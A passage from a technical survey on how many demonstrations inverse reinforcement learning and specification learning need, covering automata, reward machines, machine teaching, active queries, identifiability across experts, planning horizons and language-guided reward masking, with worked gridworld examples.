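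The drying rule also takes three states and three transitions. If adding it makes the task only 1.1 times harder to satisfy by chance, each demonstration adds 0.14 bits of evidence for the rule, and it takes 153 demonstrations to offset the 21 bits the rule adds to the description. This assumes that the description can join two automata with "and". A single automaton for the whole task has five states and eleven transitions and takes 93 bits, which is 72 more than the task without the drying rule. Justifying the rule then takes 524 demonstrations. The preference for short descriptions thus depends on the description language, and the effect is largest when there are few demonstrations.

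Bayesian learning eventually settles on the true rule, or one that predicts the same demonstrations, if the prior gives every rule in the class some probability and the expert behaves as the model assumes. But no fixed number of demonstrations is enough for every automaton, because the class contains automata with arbitrarily long descriptions, and those with longer descriptions generally need more evidence to overcome the prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe their method as a way to learn *simple* automata from simple positive examples when all demonstrations are successes.

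### The cost of the search

Computation can limit learning before data does. With four colours that can change the state, there are n⁴ⁿ · 2ⁿ automata with n states, including duplicates that differ only in the names of their states. This is about 4.3 million for three states and 3 × 10¹⁵ for five. If random actions satisfied every incorrect automaton ten times as often as the correct one, learning would need 8 demonstrations with three states and only 17 with five, despite there being about 700 million times as many candidates. In practice, the five-state class also contains more incorrect automata that differ from the correct one in a single rarely used transition, and ruling these out takes many more demonstrations.

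Ordinary gradient descent can adjust reward weights gradually, but not an automaton's transitions, because they are discrete. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, most methods either list candidate specifications one by one or make small random changes to a formula. Their algorithm, DISS, guesses which runs the task accepts or rejects and looks for a small automaton that agrees with the guesses.

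Scoring a single candidate can also take a lot of computation, because computing q exactly is #P-complete in general (among the hardest counting problems). Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compute q less often by using known implications between formulas. Along a chain in which each formula implies the next, they need to score only the strictest of those that accept the same demonstrations.

### When the true task is outside the class

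Suppose the robot has to visit two brown tiles after it steps in water. The grammar behind the 930 candidates allows "since" only between single colours or their negations, so no candidate can require two brown tiles. The ordinary drying rule accepts every demonstration of the stricter task and may well rank above the other candidates. More demonstrations then make the learner more certain of a rule under which the robot charges after visiting one brown tile.

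The learner can sometimes detect this by comparing the demonstrations with what the most probable rule predicts. If half of the wet runs that satisfy the drying rule visit only one brown tile, the probability that ten wet demonstrations all visit two is about 1 in 1,000. A mismatch this large suggests that a rule is missing, or that the expert has a habit the model doesn't include. The posterior probabilities can't reveal the problem because they only compare the candidates with one another.

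If no candidate specification accepts all the demonstrations, a learner that assumes a perfect expert gives every candidate a likelihood of zero. A learner that allows for an imperfect expert will instead treat the rejected demonstrations as mistakes.

Some goals, such as running as fast as possible, aren't yes-or-no rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give this example, but reply that a yes-or-no task can often produce the same behaviour. If a runner risks entering a losing state at every step, "win the race" already gives the runner a reason to hurry. A yes-or-no task works less well for an expert who weighs a longer route against a small chance of getting wet, because the specification would have to include how much extra distance the expert accepts for a given reduction in that chance.

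When a class of specifications doesn't contain the right rule, researchers usually use a larger class. Finite automata can count to two with one more state, and in principle they can express any rule about colours that needs a fixed amount of memory. But a larger class is harder to search, needs longer descriptions, and contains more rules that fit the demonstrations almost equally well. A larger class of automata still can't express a rule about the depth of the water if the learner observes only colours.

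### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a numerical reward at each transition, so it can express degrees of success as well as memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study how to infer one from an expert's behaviour. The learner sees the expert's states and actions and the labels of the states, such as their colours, but not the rewards or the machine's internal states, called nodes. The expert follows the maximum-entropy model over many steps, with discounted rewards.

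If the expert behaves differently on the same tile after two different label histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. For example, if the expert leaves a tile for a brown tile after "plain, blue" but for the charger after "plain, plain", the two histories led to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories, looks for the smallest machine that separates them, and then finds rewards that explain the behaviour.

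Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a machine equivalent to the true one if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly for all label histories up to length

S · u²,

where u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. To see why this length is enough, imagine running the true machine and the learned machine side by side. Together with the robot's tile, they can be in at most S · u · u combinations. A longer history has to repeat one of these combinations, and the learner can cut out the loop without changing where either machine ends up. So if a long pair of histories exposes an error, a shorter pair exposes it too.

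On the grid with three nodes, the bound on history length is 64 × 9 = 576 steps. It does not bound the number of demonstrations, and with five kinds of tile there could be more than 10⁴⁰² label histories of that length. Much shorter histories can be enough. In a patrol task with 16 states and four nodes, Shehab and colleagues recovered the machine from histories of length 6, although the bound was 256.

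Two machines are "equivalent" if they produce the same expert behaviour, so equivalent machines can still differ in important ways. In one block-stacking task, the expert acts at random after either success or permanent failure, because its actions no longer affect its reward. The learner can therefore merge success and permanent failure into one node.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) prove in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that the same bound on length holds when the labels are also unknown and the learner has to work out which states share a label. This partly addresses the problem of missing labels, but the proof still assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy.

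With a finite set of demonstrations, the learner has to estimate that policy from frequencies. Shehab and colleagues treat two histories as different only if a confidence test supports this at some state. With A actions and n visits after a given history, the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated action probabilities exceeds ε with probability at most

(2ᴬ − 2) · exp(−nε²/2).

The test sets ε to half the sum of the absolute differences between the two observed policies' action probabilities. Suppose a wet robot on a certain tile goes north 75% of the time and east 25%, while a dry robot does the reverse. The differences sum to 1, so ε = 0.5. At a 5% error level, the test needs 51 visits to the tile after each history. If each history leads to this tile in 1% of runs, collecting those visits takes about 5,100 demonstrations. If the differences sum to only 0.2, the test needs 1,266 visits,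 or about 127,000 demonstrations.

In a simulated block-stacking task with a three-node machine, Shehab and colleagues found that two machines remained possible after both 5,000 and 100,000 demonstrations, and only the true one after a million, counting machines that differ only in node names as the same. So a small machine can still need many demonstrations. The 2018-style likelihood uses a short list of candidates and a known model of success, whereas this method has to detect differences in how often a noisy expert takes each action after particular histories.

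### What the theorems guarantee

No theorem for specifications appears to match the result for per-state rewards, for which Metelli and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that grow at the same rate. The test for reward machines controls the error for each pair of histories. A sample complexity for the whole machine would also depend on how rare the decisive histories are and how much the expert's behaviour differs between them. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) proves that an agent learning a reward machine through reinforcement learning converges, but only in the limit. One of its sufficient conditions is that episodes last longer than 2^(M+1) · (N + 1) − 1 steps, where M and N are the sizes of the environment and the machine. For 64 tiles and three nodes, this is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ steps.

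The calculation for 930 rules gives a finite guarantee, but it assumes the maximum-entropy expert and known values of k and of the probability that a demonstration breaks a strict rival. No guarantee of recovering the rule is possible without some assumption about how the expert chooses among accepted runs. If the expert always stays dry, no number of demonstrations can distinguish the drying rule from "never touch water".

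Performing the task is easier. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a learner that sees questions, each paired with one of possibly many correct answers, and knows only that the rule for correctness belongs to a given class. On the grid, a question would be a starting tile and an answer would be a whole run. According to the paper, the number of demonstrations needed to perform nearly as well as the expert grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. The paper also shows that maximising the likelihood can fail in this setting.

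If the expert is perfect and moves on the grid are deterministic, the learner's failures grow at most logarithmically with the number of rules. The learner gives each of the 930 rules a weight of 1. For each new starting tile, it chooses the run whose accepting rules have the largest total weight, then receives the expert's run. It deletes every rule that rejects the expert's run and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's run but rejects the learner's. The total weight never rises, because the rules that accept the learner's run had at least as much weight as those that accept the expert's. But the true rule's weight doubles each time the learner's run fails. After ten failures it would be 1,024, more than the total of 930, so the learner can fail at most nine times.

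If the starting tiles are drawn independently at random and the learner uses its weights from a randomly chosen point in the sequence, 180 demonstrations are enough to keep its average failure rate on a new tile to at most 9/180 = 5%. The learner doesn't have to identify the true rule or know how the expert chooses among accepted runs. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) shows that a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε is enough even for imperfect experts, if the learner may offer at least two answers.

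Having the list of rules gives a modest saving on this grid. A learner without it could memorise one expert run for each starting tile and would fail at most 64 times, whatever the rule, compared with nine times for a learner given the 930 candidates.

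## How the choice of demonstrations changes the number needed

Most of the demonstration counts so far assume an expert who carries out the task from whatever starting point comes up. A teacher can instead choose starting points where the right behaviour reveals more about the reward, and a learner can choose where to explore or what to ask. Changing the environment or the demonstrator can also provide information that no number of demonstrations of a single policy could.

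### A teacher who knows the reward

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner can perform as well as the teacher. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the teacher knows the weights w. If a demonstration contains move a in state s, a learner that assumes a perfect expert can infer that

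w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every other move b.

Here μ(s, a) is the vector of expected discounted feature counts from making move a in state s and then following the teacher's policy. Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin (a half-space). The feasible set contains the weights that satisfy the inequalities from every state.

Many of these cuts are redundant because others already imply them. The teacher needs only a few demonstrations that together make all the non-redundant cuts, and choosing them is a version of the set cover problem. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, works out every cut from the optimal policy and removes the redundant ones. It then generates candidate demonstrations from each starting state and repeatedly adds the one that makes the most cuts still missing.

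Their two-feature example is a grid with two rows of three tiles, all white except for a grey one in the middle of the top row. The episode ends at the top-left tile. Let w₀ be the weight on white and w₁ the weight on grey, with a discount factor of 0.9. From the top-right corner, the optimal policy takes four steps around the grey tile instead of two steps across it, so

w₀ · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≥ w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.81w₀,

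which simplifies to 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The only other cut that matters is w₀ ≤ 0, because a robot that earned reward on white tiles would put off ending the episode. If a white tile costs 1, the grey tile must therefore cost at least 2.539.

One demonstration from the top-right corner makes both cuts. A demonstration from the bottom-middle tile, where the robot goes left and then up, reveals less. Going up and then left would take just as long, so the choice shows only that grey is no better than white. A learner could then settle on weights of −1 for white and −2 for grey. With those weights, it would cross the grey tile from the top-right corner, because crossing has a discounted return of −3.61 and going around has one of −4.10.

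Only the direction of the weights affects behaviour, and the possible directions span 360°. The demonstration from the bottom-middle tile narrows this range to 45°, while the one from the corner narrows it to 21.5°, which no further demonstration can reduce. If each episode starts at random on one of the five tiles other than the last, one in five demonstrations starts in that corner on average, and no other route passes through it. A learner then needs 14 random demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing the corner demonstration, which a teacher would pick first.

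Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. They compared it with randomly chosen pairs and with an earlier method that picks the demonstrations that most reduce the estimated volume of the remaining weights.

| How the pairs were chosen | Average number of pairs | Wrong actions by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% |
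| SCOT, keeping redundant cuts | 66.7 | 0.6% |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% |
| Smallest remaining volume | 8.5 | 18.6% |

The volume method stops too early when the teacher shows two equally good moves in one state. The inequalities from those moves together force an exact equality between weights. The remaining region is then flat, so it has zero volume even though it may still contain very different weights.

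With about the same number of examples, random selection led to about 15 times as many wrong actions as SCOT. Results from the hand-picked demonstrations used in some specification studies are therefore not comparable with results from random ones.

Even 17 pairs may not be the minimum. Brown and Niekum claim that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the optimum, but this guarantee normally applies to making as many cuts as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When the goal is to make every cut with as few demonstrations as possible, the standard guarantee is that a greedy method like SCOT uses at most 1 + ln m times the minimum number, where m is the number of cuts. With 20 cuts, that is at most about four times the minimum.

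A learner can learn more from each demonstration if it knows someone is teaching it. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm, BIO-IRL, favours rewards under which the demonstrations would be both optimal and a good choice for teaching. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, it learned from SCOT's demonstrations faster than a standard Bayesian method did. The same reasoning can mislead a learner if the demonstrator is just doing the task, because the absence of a more informative demonstration is then not evidence about the reward.

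### A learner that chooses where to look

SCOT requires the optimal policy as input, so a learner can't use it to choose queries, but Brown and Niekum used it as a benchmark for learners that do. On 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features, each learner chose a state and received an optimal 20-step trajectory starting there. As queries accumulated, querying the state with the most uncertain move did no better than querying at random. Querying the state where the learner's best-guess policy risked the largest loss did nearly as well as SCOT. One likely reason is that the best move can be uncertain even when the choice matters little, for instance when two routes are about equally good.

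With per-state rewards and an unknown environment, the learner also has to find out where actions lead. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) presents an algorithm for this called AceIRL, which has to reach a state before it can observe the expert's action there. After each batch of episodes, AceIRL updates a margin of error for every entry of the reward. It then plans the exploration that should most reduce uncertainty about policies that might still be optimal, and spends little effort on regions that only bad policies visit.

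Lindner and colleagues aim for good performance from the starting state, which is an easier goal than recovering the whole feasible set to within ε everywhere. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the number of samples is of order H⁵SA/ε², the same as their bound for a learner that can query any state. A second bound is smaller when every action the expert rejects is clearly worse than the best one, but it gives no improvement when some rejected actions are nearly as good.

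In simulations of a junction with four paths, only one of which led to a reward, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring its loss below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. Random exploration needed about 17,800, and a simpler version of AceIRL that explores wherever uncertainty is currently largest needed 24,200. A learner that could sample all states and actions uniformly, without having to travel to them, needed 1,900. Being able to query any state therefore saved many more samples than AceIRL's exploration strategy did. On small random problems and a small gridworld, AceIRL had no clear advantage over random exploration.

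### Questions about an automaton

Questions can help even more with specifications, because correct demonstrations never show what the rule forbids. L\*, a standard algorithm, learns an automaton from two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether the rule accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole automaton and receives either confirmation that the automaton is correct or a counterexample, which is a sequence the automaton gets wrong.

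The run "blue, brown, yellow" satisfies the drying rule, so it is a counterexample to "never touch water". The run "blue, yellow" breaks the drying rule, so it is a counterexample to a rule that accepts everything. With three automaton states, five kinds of tile and counterexamples of at most 15 steps, L\* needs at most about 600 membership queries and three proposals. These limits hold for every three-state automaton. By Gold's theorem, no such guarantee is possible for the full class of finite automata if the learner sees only positive examples.

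*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts L\* to learn automata that output rewards. The agent answers the queries itself, without an expert. To answer a membership query, it tries to produce the queried sequence of labels and observes the rewards it receives. To test a proposed automaton, it trains on the rewards the automaton predicts and looks for an episode in which the real rewards differ. In two simulated worlds, the method reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than the three methods in the comparison, some of which never reached one.

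These results concern environment samples and assume that the agent can observe rewards, so they don't show how many demonstrations or expert answers IRL would need. An expert could answer membership queries by judging individual runs, but checking a whole automaton for errors would be much harder.

### When more of the same stops helping

A noisy expert's choices show how strongly it prefers one move to another, but they don't fully determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that with S states and A actions, even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy leaves S values free. The reward has SA entries, while the policy contains only S(A − 1) independent probabilities. On the grid, a reward for each tile and move has 256 entries, and the policy supplies 192 equations. More recordings of the same policy make these equations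 more precise but don't add any new ones.

An expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can supply the missing equations. Suppose a robot at a junction can take one of two routes. The first gives a reward of x now and nothing on the next step, and the second gives nothing now and y on the next step. Both routes then lead to the same place, with no other choices on the way. Under the maximum-entropy model, an agent with discount factor γ takes the first route with log-odds x − γy, where log-odds means the logarithm of the ratio of the two routes' probabilities.

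If x and y are both 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the first route 52.5% of the time, so the learner finds that x − 0.9y = 0.1. The values x = 0.55 and y = 0.5 fit equally well, and no further data from this agent can rule them out. A less patient agent with γ = 0.5 takes the first route 62.2% of the time, which gives x − 0.5y = 0.5. The two equations have only one solution, x = y = 1.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how different the two agents are. To estimate y with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 5,200 observations of each agent at the junction. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89, the two equations are almost identical and the learner needs about 8 million observations of each. Cao and colleagues note more generally that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward if the system of equations is nearly singular.

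Different transition probabilities can also separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant, which never affects behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments differ enough. It puts the discounted transition probabilities of both environments into a matrix with SA rows and 2S columns, and proves that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1. On the 64-tile grid, this means that 127 of the 256 rows must be linearly independent.

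In Rolland and colleagues' experiments, two experts passed this test in all 100 random environments with 18 states. Two experts also passed on a 10×10 grid where moves went astray with probability 0.2 for one expert and 0.4 for the other, and on a grid where only their discount factors differed. The test assumes both policies are fully known, so it shows whether enough demonstrations would identify the reward, but not how many are enough.

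### Ambiguity that no expert can remove

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify a per-state reward when part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as wind or market conditions might. For example, if the reward includes a bonus on windy days and the robot can't affect the wind, the bonus doesn't change the robot's decisions in any environment.

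A learner can still act well despite this. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which determines whether every reward that explains the observed experts also produces optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. They observed experts on a grid under different wind distributions. After four experts, observing more added nothing, and the learned reward produced the optimal policy under wind conditions that none of the experts had faced.

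Restricting the reward to a few features can remove the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues studied a 400-state model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes independently of its decisions. With a separate reward for each state and action, the matrix for two experts has rank 552 instead of the required 799, and no number of additional experts would identify the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two experts identify all three weights exactly. These features rule out a separate bonus for good market conditions, so the result depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the three.

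A learner that can design the environments needs only on the order of log(d/ε) of them to identify a reward on d states to within ε, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A tournament shows why the number can be logarithmic. In each environment, the learner pairs up states and lets the expert choose which one of each pair to stay in forever. With 64 states, six rounds find the best and worst, whose rewards the learner can set to 1 and 0.

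On every tile except the best and worst, the next environment lets the expert either stay there or take an even gamble between those two. The expert's choice shows whether the tile is worth more than 0.5. Two more rounds with adjusted odds determine every tile's value to within 0.07, so nine environments are enough for ε = 0.1. But the learner needs more than nine demonstrations, because it must see the expert's choice on nearly every tile in several of these environments.

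### Several imperfect demonstrators

Different demonstrators can also help within a single environment, even if none of them is optimal. Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that data from suboptimal demonstrators shrink the feasible set when an optimal demonstrator is also available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes the need for the optimal one. Each demonstrator k has a limit εₖ on how much worse its policy can be than the best policy under the true reward. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

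Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. It is certain to shrink the set if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs already covered and α is the share of its time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. With 50 pairs covered and α = 20%, the limit must be below 0.004 when the reward is scaled so that its entries sum to 1. The set can also shrink when the limit is higher than α/Z.

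The paper measures the remaining error as the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. Its first guarantee applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The error is then at most the total difference between the visiting frequencies of the mixture and the optimal policy, plus the mixture's average limit.

The second guarantee doesn't require any near-optimal behaviour. Take a reward that the learner ought to reject, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. For each demonstrator,

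demonstrator's loss = optimal policy's loss + demonstrator's shortfall relative to the optimal policy.

If some demonstrator's shortfall is more than εₖ − δ, its total loss exceeds εₖ and the learner rejects the reward. When the demonstrators are varied enough for the learner to reject every such reward, the remaining error is at most δ. The limits εₖ must be accurate, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward and one that is much too high excludes almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that users may not know these limits and suggests tuning them.

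A gridworld experiment tested both situations on 20 random 20×20 maps, each with 20 shortcut portals. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the average loss of the optimal policy under the learned reward.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
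| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the bottom two rows, no demonstrator ever improves on the others, yet the feasible-set method recovers most of what they know collectively. The maximum-entropy method gained almost nothing from the same 2,000 trajectories. It tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including the detours that most of them take around each portal. But the feasible-set method also compares the demonstrators with a baseline policy it assumes is much worse, so part of its advantage may come from this extra information.

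The paper repeated the test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. The researchers checked how often the learned model scored the optimal response above a nearly correct one. With the feasible-set method, this share rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from a constant reward. The researchers did not train a policy on the learned scores, so the test doesn't show how well a language model would use the tools after such training.

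## Experiments with per-state, feature-based and neural rewards

The bounds so far are for the worst case, so a learner may need far fewer demonstrations on an ordinary task. Experiments measure how many it needs in practice, but the number depends on how researchers define success. Some check how often the learner picks the expert's action, some measure the total reward it earns, and others test whether the learned reward ranks trajectories correctly.

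### Early comparisons on grids

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128×128 grid of 16,384 tiles. The grid's 64 features divided it into square regions of 256 tiles, and all the tiles in a region shared one weight. Abbeel and Ng compared the algorithm with a learner that copied the expert on tiles where it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere. The copying learner needed far more demonstrations because it could not generalise from one tile to another.

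Shared weights help less when the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which assumes only that states with similar features have similar rewards. It tested this on Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, where a tile's reward depends on the combination of colours nearby. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) tested a neural-network reward on the same world. The network did worse than the Gaussian process with few demonstrations and caught up as the number grew.

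On a second world, Binaryworld, the network did better than the Gaussian process. A tile's reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine tiles in the 3×3 block centred on it are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum that gives all nine tiles the same weight can only rise or fall steadily with the number of blue tiles, so it cannot fit this reward with any number of demonstrations. A parameterisation with few weights therefore needs less data only if it can express the reward.

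Komanduru and Honorio also compared different reward forms at equal data in simulations, though the data were environment samples instead of demonstrations. The five methods in their 2021 test were three that find a reward for each state by optimisation, a Bayesian method and the Gaussian-process method. The test puts the Gaussian-process method at a disadvantage because that method uses a different model of the expert and may not make the expert's policy exactly optimal even when the transition probabilities are exact. The results are also little guide to tasks that require planning, because the discount factor was only 0.1 and a reward three steps away counted for a thousandth of its value.

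### Why a shorter planning horizon can help

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) report in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with few demonstrations can do better by planning less far ahead than the expert, using a discount factor γ lower than the expert's γ₀. A discount factor of γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.5 gives two.

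Suppose the learner's estimate is 0.1 too high on a tile where the robot can stay indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, this error adds up to 10, which is enough to keep the robot there instead of going to the charger for a single reward of 1. With γ = 0.5, it adds up to only 0.2. But a short horizon can lead the robot to the wrong place too. For a single reward of 0.1 one step away and a single reward of 1 five steps away, the discounted values are 0.099 and 0.951 with γ = 0.99, but 0.05 and 0.031 with γ = 0.5, so the robot with the shorter horizon chooses the smaller reward.

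The main theorem of Xu and colleagues adds up these two effects. For N recorded state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, it states that the loss in any state is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2/(1 − γ)² · √(log(S · |Π| / 2δ) / 2N) + (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

Here |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal under some reward when the discount factor is γ. If h = 1/(1 − γ) is the learner's horizon and γ₀ = 0.99, the bound simplifies to

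2h² · √(log(S · |Π| / 2δ) / 2N) + 100 − h.

The first term is the loss from errors in the reward, and it grows with the square of the horizon. The second is the loss from not planning far enough ahead.

The rewards in Xu and colleagues' theorem may depend on the action, so a reward of 1 for the action a policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action makes that policy optimal at any discount factor. |Π| is therefore always A^S. This contradicts their argument that a longer horizon also makes |Π| larger, from a single policy at γ = 0 to nearly every policy as γ approaches 1. The trade-off comes only from the horizon itself. The table shows the discount factor that minimises the bound for 100 states and four actions, with δ = 5%.

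| Recorded state-action pairs | Best discount factor | Bound on the loss (at most 100 is possible) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | close to 0 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 98.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 95.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 85.3 |

These guarantees establish almost nothing. The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the distance from the true reward to the *nearest* reward that fits the data, but the learner may pick a different one. For a deterministic expert, this distance is always zero, because the expert takes all the recorded actions and so the true reward fits the data. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why a shorter horizon might help than as a guarantee.

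### The measured curves

Xu and colleagues tested two methods, Ng and Russell's linear programme with per-state rewards and maximum entropy with a weighted sum of features. Two of the four tasks were grids with rewards only at goals, one 10×10 with four goals and the other 15×15 with six. The other two were versions of Objectworld, one with a linear reward and one with a non-linear reward. The expert's discount factor was 0.99. For each amount of data, they gave the learner a range of smaller discount factors (or shorter horizons, for maximum entropy) and counted the states in which its action differed from the expert's. They did this in ten random environments per task.

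With limited data, the number of errors fell as the discount factor rose towards a best value, and climbed sharply above it. The best value was below 0.99 for both methods, in all four tasks and at every amount of data.

The best value changed with the amount of data in a more surprising way. It was high when data were very scarce, dropped sharply as data were added, and then rose gradually. The bound predicts only the final rise. Xu and colleagues attribute the high starting value to the benefit of extrapolation. With almost no data, the learner's estimate is poor whatever the horizon, but planning far ahead at least lets it infer actions in nearby states it has never seen. This explanation is plausible, but the bound has no term for this benefit.

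When the data covered most states, the linear programme made few errors even at very small discount factors, because a per-state reward can reproduce each recorded action. Maximum entropy could not do this, since its features don't let it reward each action separately, and its errors fell at first as the horizon grew. The more flexible per-state reward therefore had the advantage, but the methods also make different assumptions about the expert, so not all of this difference comes from the form of the reward.

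The learner can choose a good discount factor using only the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues held back 20% of the recorded pairs, learned a reward from the rest at each of 20 discount factors, and kept the discount factor that best predicted the held-back actions. The resulting policies made almost as few errors as policies tuned with access to the expert's action in every state, and fewer than policies that used the true discount factor of 0.99. The search takes extra computation but gets better policies from the same demonstrations.

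### Per-state rewards on unvisited states

In theory, a per-state reward is least reliable in states where the expert was not observed. The error counts above combine visited and unvisited states, so they are only an indirect test of this. If 100 pairs are drawn uniformly from 100 states, each state has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missing from the data, so about 37 states would be missing. A learner that copied the expert on the other 63 and picked one of four moves at random on the missing ones would make about 27 errors. With 300 pairs, about five states would be missing and the learner would make about four errors.

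The linear programme can reproduce recorded actions at almost any discount factor, so most of its errors with limited data are probably on unvisited states. Much of the drop in errors when the discount factor first rose from near zero must therefore have come from unvisited states too. Planning makes this possible. If the expert's moves on a few tiles suggest a high reward at the charger, the learner can work out how to reach it from tiles where it has never seen the expert.

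These results suggest that per-state rewards do worse on unvisited states, as the theory predicts, but not as badly as memorised actions would. Planning helps a learner reach a known reward but can't reveal an unknown one. If no demonstration passes near a patch of lava, a per-state learner has no evidence that those tiles should have a low reward. A learner with one weight for all red tiles can infer the low reward from demonstrations near lava elsewhere.

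### Language that points to the relevant inputs

Neural rewards can also fail by relying on inputs that happen to vary with the relevant ones. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug across a table, and in all five demonstrations a person sits on the same side as a laptop. A reward for keeping away from the laptop and a reward for keeping away from the person would both fit the data. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which inputs the reward should depend on.

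Their network receives 19 numbers. Twelve describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand, and seven give the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model GPT-4o marks every number as relevant or irrelevant, and for this instruction it should keep the six coordinates of the hand and the laptop. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the network if its reward changes. The quantity to minimise is

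(how badly the reward explains the demonstrations) + λ · (how much the reward changes when irrelevant inputs change),

where λ sets the balance between the two.

In the simulated tests, a user could want, dislike or ignore each of five features: closeness to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the tilt of the mug. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the user who ignores everything. Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 of them, then fine-tuned on 30 new ones. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen trajectories. For comparison, they trained the same network with the instructions but without the relevance marks.

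With the marks, the network did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. Without them, it needed 4.7 times as many on average to do equally well (the abstract gives 4.7 as the maximum). For 40 preferences, that means about 940 demonstrations instead of 200. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the irrelevant inputs, which took up to 33% more data than the penalty. Deletion worked poorly with the language model's own marks, probably because the network could not recover an input that the model had wrongly removed.

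The method also worked on a real robot arm, which two people guided by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The learned reward was then used to pick the best of a set of test trajectories. The gap between the chosen trajectory and the truly best one was 44.8% smaller than with the network without marks, and 59.4% smaller when the marks contained no mistakes.

The instruction and the language model supply information that would otherwise have to come from demonstrations. Identifying one of 242 preferences takes just under 8 bits, and an instruction that names what to approach or avoid may contain most of them. The network then uses the demonstrations mainly to learn how the words relate to coordinates. Since both networks received the instructions, the factor of 4.7 measures only the additional saving from the relevance marks.

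Demonstrations can also clarify an instruction. When the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table", GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the user might have meant. In a test with six preferences, each about a single object, its suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

### Few demonstrations and many environment samples

Adversarial imitation uses some of the smallest numbers of demonstrations. It repeatedly trains the learner on an updated reward, and each round of training requires new environment samples.

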